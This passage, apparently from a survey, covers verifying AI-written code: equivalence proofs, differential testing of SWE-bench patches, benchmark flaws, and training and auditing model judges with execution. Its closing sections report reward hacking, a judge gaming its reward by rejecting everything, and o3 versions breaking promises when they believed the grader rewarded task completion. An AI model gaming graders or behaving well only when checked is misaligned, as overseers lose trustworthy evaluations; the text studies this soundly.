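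With GPT-6.1 Sol, R2C2 averaged 23 minutes and $2.91 per program, although one program with three nested loops cost $44. It also succeeded on a 312-line image-compression library, where the proof for reading files took 12.6 hours and the proof for writing them took 7. This is affordable for important code, but far slower than running a thousand tests. R2C2 has not yet covered anything close to a large software project.

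In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, with human guidance, to prove one stage of the CertiCoq compiler correct. The proof applies to every program that the stage compiles, so nobody has to compare the results one by one.

The largest projects so far concern properties other than whether two programs behave the same. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, made with the verification company Theorem. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the length of these proofs at a billion lines of Rocq. The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors. They apply to inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details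 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a machine-checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that writing these has become the bottleneck now that language models can do much of the proving. Equivalence is easier to specify, because the reference program already defines what the candidate should do. Theorem's *lf-lean* uses this to translate 1,276 formal statements from Rocq to Lean. One general definition of a correct translation covered all of them, and the project took about two person-days of human work.

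Someone must still define the valid inputs and describe how the language and its libraries behave. Kim and colleagues set the input rules by hand, and their proofs rely on formal descriptions of 74 C and Rust library functions. If one of those descriptions is wrong, the real programs may differ despite a flawless proof.

Differential testing is one way to look for such mistakes. *Lean*, a set of slides about the proof assistant, describes how the developers of Cedar, a language for access permissions, prove properties of a model written in Lean. They then compare that model with the Rust program that customers use, running about 100 million random tests every night. If the tests are independent, a night with no differences is evidence that the model and the program differ on fewer than about one in 33 million of the inputs that the generator produces.

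## What it shows when two programs differ

Suppose a language model rewrites a function and reports that its behaviour is unchanged. If the old version returns 3 on some valid input and the new one returns 4, the report is false, whichever number is right. Now suppose the model was fixing a bug and says that its patch is correct. If the project's official fix returns 3 and the patch returns 4, the patch may be wrong, the official fix may be wrong, or the bug report may allow either answer.

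### Equivalence and correctness

If a candidate program and a reference program behave differently on a valid input, they are not equivalent, whichever behaviours are acceptable. The candidate is correct if it behaves acceptably on every valid input, so the difference alone proves it incorrect only when the reference's behaviour is the only acceptable one on that input. If several behaviours are acceptable, both programs may be right, and if the reference's behaviour is not acceptable, the reference is wrong. Often nobody has decided which behaviours are acceptable.

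When a program gives different results after a refactoring, the only open questions are usually whether the input is valid and whether the difference counts as observable behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) normally calls for an engineer to review each generated test before a project adopts it, but suggests that a project might safely skip this review for disposable tests, such as those that check for any change in behaviour after a refactoring.

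A bug fix involves both kinds of claim. The fixed program should be equivalent to the original on inputs the bug did not affect, and correct on the rest.

### Patches that passed SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks, each based on an issue (a bug report or request) that the developers of a Python project had resolved. An agent sees the issue and the code and writes a patch. The patch passes if it succeeds on the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. In the PatchDiff study, Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches from three 2024 agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). They first ran all of each project's test files, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

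PatchDiff then looked for further differences between each patch and the official fix.

1. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records the chain of calls from each test to any function that the patch changed.
2. In each chain, it picks the first function outside the test files as a target. The developers' tests call this function directly, so the developers usually have definite expectations of it.
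3. It keeps up to ten targets, preferring those with the fewest calls between them and the changed code.
4. For each target, GPT-4o mini receives both patches, the relevant code and an example chain of calls for each patch. The model compares the patches and writes ten test files that should pass with one and fail with the other.
5. If a file does not separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model has two chances to repair it.
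6. PatchDiff discards unstable tests, using the 20-run filter described earlier, and tests that reach the changed code without going through a target.

The remaining tests separated 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) from the official fix. Of these, 215 had passed all the project's own tests. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff separated 56, while the general test generators Pynguin and CoverUp separated none, largely because they often failed to produce any tests.

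Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand.

| Verdict | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 11 broke other behaviour, 6 fixed only part of the problem, 3 made harmful unrelated changes and 2 contained plain mistakes |
| Right | 4 | In 2 cases the official fix had made an unrelated change, and in 2 the test used an invalid input |
| Unsettled | 51 | The issue did not say which behaviour its author wanted |

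If the sample is typical, about 11% of all the passing patches were certainly wrong. This figure includes patches that failed the project's own tests but that PatchDiff did not distinguish from the official fix. If all the unsettled patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Counting only the certain errors lowers the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points on average, while counting every difference as an error lowers them by 17.

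### An imaginary coordinate

One of the 22 wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that SymPy failed to create the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. The error message was "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates were real.

SymPy checks each coordinate `a` by calling `im(a)`, which gives its imaginary part, and raises the error if the result counts as true. With evaluation off, `im(a)` returns an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even if its value would be zero.

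The official fix raises the error only if SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both allow the point (1, 2), and both pass the benchmark's tests. With evaluation off, PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with coordinates i and 1. The official fix raises the error, but CodeStory's patch creates the point.

The issue includes no request to change how SymPy treats imaginary coordinates. The original program rejected such points, and its error message gives the rule, so the patch broke behaviour that it should have preserved. A reviewer with only the patches would have to look up how two other SymPy functions work to see this, while the test shows it in one line.

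### SWE-bench Verified since the study

The official tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem under another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the issue did not describe. For example, one SymPy task describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.

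Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce official fixes, or close details of them, from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. A co-creator of SWE-bench put the top score at 93.9% in the April 2026 Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A model with that score fails about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least 50 of the 82 that the audit found flawed. Memory of the official fixes is a likely explanation. If so, a patch that matches the official fix may still work, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have solved the problem unaided.

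OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of these tasks have tests that reject correct patches, and others have tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes.

### Why differences remain unsettled

Wang and colleagues could not settle two-thirds of the differences they inspected because the issues did not specify enough. One issue concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user could not save a figure with pickle, Python's format for storing objects, because pickle could not store the figure's `canvas` object. CodeStory's patch removes the canvas before saving, so it is missing when the user loads the figure, whereas the official fix makes it available after loading. In the issue, the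 user asks only for saving to work. Whether a loaded figure needs its canvas depends on what people want to do with the figure, which further tests cannot reveal.

Harman and colleagues note that engineers may also disagree about what a program should do, and suggest that, for practical purposes, the author of the change should decide.

Other differences occur on inputs outside the program's intended use, as in two of the four patches that Wang and colleagues judged right. An input can also be legal but too unusual to matter. In *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, Pradel (2025) found that a change to the scientific library SciPy made a statistical function fail on lists of extreme integers. The developers confirmed the bug but decided not to fix it, because it was unlikely to arise in practice and a fix would affect a lot of code.

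A patch may also do more than the official fix. This explained 21 of the 77 differences in the PatchDiff sample, and in 13 of those the patch handled additional situations, such as special inputs. An extra safety check may please some users but cause problems for others who rely on inputs it now rejects. Extra changes deserve some suspicion, since faults in them accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

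Finally, the reference may be wrong. Pradel found 11 changes that had fixed a bug by accident. One was meant to speed up the grouping of data in pandas, a data-analysis library. The old version stopped with an error if the column used for grouping contained a missing value, but the new version handled it correctly. Such an input disproves a claim that the change preserved behaviour, but it is no reason to undo the change. The maintainers might still want to know about the difference, for example to add the fix to older releases.

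### Asking a model which differences were intended

The description of a change often indicates which differences its author wanted. Testora, the tool that Pradel built, gives a language model this description, the developers' discussion, a test and its output before and after the change. The model answers five questions:

- Is the difference important?
- Could it be due to randomness?
- Does the test use only public functions?
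- Are its inputs legal?
- Does the difference match the developer's intent?

Testora reports the difference only if all five answers point to a problem.

One SciPy change was supposed to let an entropy function accept more kinds of array. It also changed the function's result for a list of 14 integers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description suggested a new formula, so the model classified the difference as unintended. The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

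Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand and found that only 25 were unintended. With GPT-4o mini, Testora caught 15 of the 25 and raised about 11 false alarms. When the model answered only one question about intent, it caught about 23 but raised more than 70 false alarms.

Later results suggest this judgement is still difficult. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents ORION. Before writing any tests, ORION lists the behaviour that a change should preserve and the behaviour it should alter. For example, a change to the video downloader yt-dlp was supposed to make it skip dead links. ORION listed downloading from working links as behaviour to preserve, and its test showed that the new code rejected working links too.

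Fu and colleagues tested ORION on 154 changes, half of which had introduced a bug. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, ORION flagged 64% of the faulty changes but also 44% of the clean ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 42% and 17% respectively. ORION had the best F1 score, which combines the share of bugs caught with the share of alarms that are real, at 0.61. But a tool that flagged every change would have scored 0.67.

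ORION was more useful for finding possible bugs for people to check. Fu and colleagues ran it on 1,459 recently merged changes and identified nine likely bugs, and the projects' maintainers confirmed eight of them. They recommend that developers review its findings and that projects not let it block changes automatically.

### Catching tests at Meta

Meta uses a similar approach on systems with hundreds of millions of lines of code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a "weak catch" as a test that passes on the code before a change and fails on the code after it, and a "strong catch" as a weak catch whose failure reveals a real bug. A weak catch is evidence that behaviour changed, but someone still has to decide whether it should have.

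Meta's system runs overnight on changes that another tool has rated as risky. Its more successful method works as follows.

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change and lists ways in which an attempt to achieve it could go wrong.
2. The system creates a deliberately faulty version of the old code for each risk.
3. It generates tests that pass on the old code and fail on a faulty version.
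4. It runs those tests on the real change and saves any that fail.

This method produced a weak catch for 7.9% of the changes it tested. A simpler method, which treats the change as the faulty version, produced one for 4.0%. These tests are never added to the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them (Meta, 2026).

Most weak catches are false alarms, so the system filters them with fixed rules and model judges. The rules check for signs of a false alarm, such as a broken stand-in for another component. They also flag any change in behaviour as suspicious if the author's stated aim was to refactor the code or remove unused parts. The judges are Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each receives the test, its failure, the change and the inferred purpose, then rates how likely the failure is to reveal an unexpected bug.

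Discarding the catches the judges rated lowest cut the number people had to review by about 70%. When the judges dismissed a catch as a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time. Becker and colleagues point out that a judge that dismissed everything would also have scored highly, because almost all the catches were false alarms. They believe from experience that the filter discarded no real bugs.

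People then chose which cases to raise with the engineers who had written the changes, and sent them 41 alerts between mid-September and the end of October 2025. The engineers confirmed eight (19.5%) as real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. With so few alerts, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The share would probably have been lower if people had not picked out the most promising cases first.

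Harman and colleagues suggested in 2025 that engineers would accept one false alarm in five alerts. At Meta, about four in five alerts were false, but each took only a few minutes to dismiss. Engineers received a short message describing the old and new behaviour and asking whether they expected the change, so they did not have to read a test. For example, an engineer might read that an expression used to be true and is now false. A reordering of a large data structure takes much longer to assess, so Meta's rules favour alerts that engineers can answer quickly.

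### The question that remains

A patch is correct only if it behaves as intended on every input it might receive. Once a differential test finds an input on which two programs differ, someone can answer a much narrower question, such as whether SymPy should accept a point with an imaginary coordinate, possibly without reading either program. A model judging the patch no longer has to predict the outputs, but it can still misjudge what people wanted.

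Answering even the narrow question requires knowing what the code is for. Wang and colleagues had the issue, the repository and the official fix, but could not settle 51 of 77 cases. Meta's engineers could usually answer within minutes, probably because they had just written the change and knew what they meant it to do. If an AI agent wrote the change, the best person to ask may be whoever requested it, but that person may never have considered the input in question.

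An engineer who accepts a difference on one input has not approved the other differences that the change may cause. Harman and colleagues describe this kind of human judgement as an expensive resource, to use when the benefit justifies the cost. Saving the judgements for reuse can reduce how many are needed. Wang and colleagues propose extending the benchmark with tests that expose wrong patches, so that it can reject similar patches without anyone judging them again.

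## Using execution to train and audit model judges

Developers can use test results to train both models that write code and models that judge it, because a harness can reuse a test without human input each time. They can also run code to give a judge facts to work from, resolve a disagreement between two models, and measure how often a judge is right.

### Test results as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

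1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. A harness runs each program on the task's tests and gives it a reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that programs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A differential test against a reference program can supply the reward in the second step.

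DeepSWE, an agent described in Jain's thesis, was trained with test results as its only reward and solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. The thesis also uses tests to filter training data. A model rewrote example programs to make them cleaner, and the filter kept a rewrite only if it passed the original program's tests. Training on 15% of the cleaned programs worked as well as training on the full dataset.

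If all the programs in a group pass, or all fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes a way to build training tasks from existing code, therefore keeps only tasks that produced both successes and failures. Another remedy is to add a finer-grained score from a model judge.

### Adding a judge's score to the tests

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined tests with a judge to choose between patches. An open model made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks, but at least one of the 26 was right on 64.4%, so choosing well could nearly double the score.

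Choosing patches by tests that a separate agent wrote for each task solved 43.7% of the tasks. Choosing them by the score of a model judge, which read the patch and the record of the agent's work, solved 42.8%. A hybrid of the two solved 51.0%. It keeps only the patches with the highest judge scores and drops any that do worse than the others on the project's existing tests. It then adds the judge's score, which lies between 0 and 1, to the number of new tests each patch passes, so the score only breaks ties at this stage.

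Generated tests and the model judge have different weaknesses. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones. A few tasks also had "toxic" tests, which passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The judge could separate patches that passed the same tests, but it relied heavily on the agent's account of its own work. When the judge saw only the patch, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, although the patch alone determines whether the code works. In one case, the judge approved an incorrect patch to SymPy while giving most of its attention to passages where the agent said the fix had worked.

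Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used a similar combination as a reward. If s is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, the reward is:

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if it fails them
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

The judge only ranks patches within two groups, those that pass the tests and those that fail, and a passing patch never scores lower than a failing one. A persuasive explanation therefore can't move a failing patch above a passing one, but the judge also can't move a correct patch above the passing ones if a faulty test rejects it.

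With this reward, the trained model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when training used tests alone. The difference is only 15 of 500 tasks, so some of it may be chance, but the hybrid reward also gave the best results on four other benchmarks.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
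| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The last row shows how much harm a bad judge can do. Shum and colleagues had earlier compared two judges that raised the share of tasks solved by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, when used to pick the best of several patches. When their scores were used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the first judge produced steady improvement, while the second made training collapse. Picking the best patch only requires a correct one to score highest, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt. The second judge often gave high scores to wrong patches and low scores to correct ones, which a developer would miss by testing only its top choices.

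### Training a judge on counterexamples

Execution can also train the judge itself. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ARBITER this way to judge solutions to programming contest problems. ARBITER reads the problem and one program, and can write and run its own tests. It then submits a verdict and, if it suspects the program fails when run, a diagnosis and a short generator that produces one input. A separate system, hidden from ARBITER, confirms that the input is valid and checks the program against a reference solution.

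At first, Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its verdict. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so a judge could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge also nearly stopped running code, as its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one.

They then tied most of the reward to evidence. Rejecting a wrong program now earns only 0.05 by itself. A generator that runs adds 0.05, a valid input adds 0.10, and an input that makes the program fail adds 0.75. Naming the right type of failure adds the last 0.05.

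The new reward worked much better. On 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, the judge's accuracy rose from 71.4% before training to 87.4% after. Two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so the untrained judge was only slightly more accurate than one that rejected everything. Across this benchmark and another, the judge found working counterexamples for 40.6% of wrong programs before training and 62.7% after. Claude Opus 4.8 found them for 75.7% without running any code, so ARBITER's training brought a fairly small model closer to the strongest ones.

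A working counterexample is also evidence that the judge's explanation is correct. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses. Its counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones.

Acceptances remain the weak point. ARBITER earns the full reward for accepting a program that passes the official tests, without having to supply evidence, because no single input can show that a program is correct. Deng and colleagues tried an extra penalty for accepting wrong programs but decided against it. With the penalty, the share of acceptances that were correct on the harder problems rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%.

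### Letting a judge run code

A developer can also give an existing judge tools without retraining it. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this at Apple with judges that choose the better of two answers. A model first decides whether web search or code execution would help with each answer. The system runs the chosen tools, and a model compares the answers using the results. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge chooses between the answers.

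The largest gains came on 310 hard contest problems, each with a correct solution and a GPT-4 program that had failed the tests. ArenaHard, a widely used judge, picked the correct solution 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. A judge based on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 31% to 71%. Without tools, both judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that models may prefer text that resembles their own.

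Tools didn't help everywhere. On hard maths problems, ArenaHard without tools beat every version with tools. On easy coding problems, where the stronger unaided judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. When Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 wrong judgements, they found that in 9 the system had chosen the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge was wrong with or without tools.

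Even 72% is low for pairs that the problems' own tests could tell apart. In this system, a model chose what to run and passed only its conclusion to the final judge, so evidence could get lost at either step.

Running code may even make a judge accept more faulty programs. Deng and colleagues tested the untrained version of their judge on faulty programs whose bugs the standard tests had missed. With tools, it found working counterexamples for 31% of the programs, up from 11% without tools, but it rejected only 67% of them, down from 88%. The judge may have treated an unsuccessful search for a bug as evidence that there was none. Some of the rejections without tools may also have come from a habit of rejecting programs, which this benchmark can't detect because it contains no correct ones.

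*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI uses a tool-equipped model judge to review every proposed change to its internal code. The judge can read the whole repository, which makes its comments much better than if it saw only the changed lines. In principle, it should comment only if the expected benefit of catching the problem outweighs the effort of checking the comment and the expected harm of being wrong.

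More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5-Codex*, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. These figures don't account for the bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to evaluate the comments, but it is difficult to judge a comment on code that somebody else maintains. Even on her own code, Trębacz once dismissed a comment and took an hour to discover that it was correct.

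Some developers have begun to treat a model reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release. The same model writes much of the code it reviews, so it may miss its own characteristic mistakes. A counterexample from a differential testing harness would save developers an hour of checking, whichever model found it.

### A counterexample in a debate

When two models disagree about a program, a weaker judge may have to decide between them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when such disagreement helps the judge. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question and argues for its answer. In the debate condition, a critic (another copy of the same model) independently agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is right. The comparison condition, called consultancy, has no critic.

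The table shows the gain from adding the critic, in percentage points of macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same verdict. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
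| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped with three of the five pairings, mainly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. For code alone, it helped with only one of three pairings, and that gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues conclude that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held for the three successful pairings and failed for the other two, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

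Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success and a failure on code. In the success, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. It rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge traced the input n = 3, s = 3, which passes the program's check even though the minimum sum for three nodes is 5. The judge then rejected the program.

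In the second case, the program was right for every n from 1 upwards but wrong for n = 0, and the critic said so. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The program had no such special case, so with n = 0 its loop never runs and it prints 4. Running the program with n = 0 would have shown this output, and a reference solution would have given the correct one for comparison.

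A harness can therefore guarantee part of the second condition. Whenever a critic names an input, the supervisor can use the harness to run it and show the judge both outputs. The first condition still depends on the critic finding the input. The debate can also be short. In the three successful pairings, the critic's opening statement alone was as useful as a full exchange with rebuttals.

People make similar mistakes when they can't run the code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which non-programmers decided which of two outputs a function would give, with one model arguing for each. In the first pilot, two of ten verdicts were wrong, both on the same function. The function seemed to convert 8 to base 3, which would give 22, but it subtracted where a conversion would divide, so it returned 222. The researchers abandoned the project because their models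 argued so poorly for the wrong answers that it wasn't a fair test of debate.

### Auditing a judge where code can run

Many of a supervisor's questions concern code that no harness can run. One proposal is to audit the judge on the rest.

1. Collect the judge's verdicts on all the tasks.
2. Run the code wherever possible to find out which of those verdicts are right.
3. If the judge is accurate enough there, rely on it for the other tasks.

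The third step needs more evidence than the second provides. Suppose a supervisor can run 60% of the tasks, and the judge is right on 95% of them. Those tasks contribute 57 percentage points to its overall accuracy. The other 40% of tasks could add from 0 to 40 points, so overall accuracy lies between 57% and 97%.

If the judge does at least as well as guessing on the tasks nobody can run, the lower limit rises to 77%. But ArenaHard did worse than guessing on the hard coding pairs, picking the correct solution in only 38% of them. If the judge did that badly on the tasks nobody can run, its overall accuracy would be 72%.

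Runnable tasks are also not a random sample. SWE-Gym, an earlier dataset listed by Jain and colleagues, started with 66,894 tasks from real projects and ended with 2,438 that could run, or 3.6%. More effort would have made some of the others runnable, but the selection favored tasks that were easy to set up. The 4,578 tasks that Jain and colleagues used for training came from only ten repositories.

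Such selection can mislead an audit even if the judge is equally accurate on runnable and unrunnable programs of the same size. Suppose the judge is right on 98% of small programs and 80% of large ones. If five-sixths of the runnable tasks are small, its audited accuracy is 95%. If five-sixths of the other tasks are large, its accuracy on them is 83%, and its overall accuracy is about 90%. A supervisor who knows the program sizes can correct the audit's estimate without running anything more, but only if size explains the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups. Unrunnable code may also depend on unusual hardware or undocumented services, which are hard for a judge to reason about whatever the program's size.

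The supervisor can get better evidence by drawing 50 tasks at random from the unrunnable group and doing whatever is needed to run them. If the judge is right on 45 of the 50, its accuracy on that group is probably between 79% and 96%, which puts its overall accuracy between about 89% and 95%. Those 50 runs narrow the range for overall accuracy from 40 points to about 7. If some of the 50 still won't run, the supervisor should count them as unknown and widen the range, because replacing them with easier tasks would bring back the original bias.

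Elasky and colleagues similarly advise testing debate before relying on it for a new kind of task. They would label a small sample of those tasks, measure whether the critic beats the judge, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They do not know whether their results carry over to tasks where nothing can be executed.

The supervisor can also check how the judge's accuracy changes with setup time among the runnable tasks. If accuracy stays at 95% from tasks that took a minute to set up to those that took a day, it is more plausible that it would stay there for tasks that would take a month. If it falls steadily, the supervisor should expect it to keep falling. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini made more mistakes on harder problems, which suggests that accuracy could fall.

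### How common right answers are

As the earlier example of a judge checking 1,000 rewrites showed, how far to trust an approval depends on how common right programs are. Suppose a check passes every right program and 5% of wrong ones. If a share b of the candidates are right, the chance that a passing program is right is

b / (b + 0.05 × (1 − b))

If a fifth of 1,000 candidate programs are right, 200 right programs and 40 wrong ones pass, so 83% of the programs that pass are right. If only 2% of the candidates are right, 20 right programs and 49 wrong ones pass, and that share falls to 29%. The table also shows the effect of adding a second check that has the same error rate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

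| Share of candidates that are right | Reliability of one pass | Reliability of two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |
| 2% | 29% | 89% |

The last column is no better than the middle one if the second check misses the same faults as the first, which might happen when one model writes both sets of tests.

The problem is worst on tasks that are too hard for the model writing the code, because right answers are rarest there. More attempts make it more likely that a wrong program passes. Suppose a model can't solve a task, and each of its wrong programs has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 74% after 26 attempts, the number Jain and colleagues used, and over 99% after 100. Reinforcement learning would then reward the wrong program and make others like it more common.

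An audit should measure how often the judge accepts wrong programs and rejects correct ones, not just how many of its approvals were correct, because correct programs are rarer on harder tasks. The supervisor can then recalculate how reliable the judge's approvals are for each kind of task.

### Who writes the check

A check that passes only 5% of wrong programs is good, and many tests that AI agents write are probably much worse. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub. The pull requests changed 86,156 test files, and 80.2% of those changes had a weak oracle or no explicit one. Some of these tests called a function without checking the result, and others checked only that a result existed.

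A test that doesn't check the program's result catches crashes but passes almost every other wrong program. In the formula above, the chance that a wrong program passes rises from 0.05 to nearly 1, so a pass barely changes the chance that the program is right.

Banik and colleagues searched for typical patterns in the changed lines, so they could have missed checks that a file already contained. New files avoid this problem, and the share of them with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and newer agents may write better tests. But a "strong" oracle here may only mean that the test compares a result with some expected value, which the agent may have got wrong.

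In a differential test, the reference program supplies the expected values, but an agent may write the input generator and the comparison code. A simple check on both is to plant a few known faults in a copy of the reference program and see whether the test reports them.

*CodeMidas* shows how much vetting model-written tests can need before they are used as a reward. The system checks that the tests give consistent results, looks for tasks that reveal their answers, and reviews solutions to see whether the tests passed or failed them correctly.

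### Training against a check

Training tests a check harder than ordinary use does, because it optimizes for whatever the check rewards. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model earned partial credit for programs that compiled but that the verifier could not prove correct. Its reward on the training tasks kept rising while its results on separate tasks fell behind. The paper concludes that a rising reward shows the model is getting better at satisfying the verification pipeline, but not necessarily at the original tasks.

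Better rewards can reduce the gap. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) also gives partial credit, but bases it on the share of the proof that succeeds. It adds hidden checks taken from a reference proof and a separate integrity check that can overrule the verifier. On DafnyBench tasks not used in training, the share of programs that passed verification rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

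A harder problem is that a model may learn to please the grader instead of doing what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a coding task.

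The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so further training had made its behaviour depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Neither version was a product, and o3 is now an old model, but the researchers expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. Models have also interfered with the checks on their own work.

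This weakens the audit argument for any judge that learned from execution. If the judge gives careful verdicts because it expects a harness to check them, it will do well on every task in the audit, but its verdicts may be worse on code that nobody can run. Hiding which tasks the supervisor can run would help, although the code often reveals this. Højmark and colleagues' method suggests a more direct test, in which a developer could train two copies of a judge to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then compare their verdicts on the same unrunnable programs. If the verdicts differ, the judge's decisions depend on what it believes the grader rewards, and its score on runnable code is a poor guide to its accuracy on code that can't be run.
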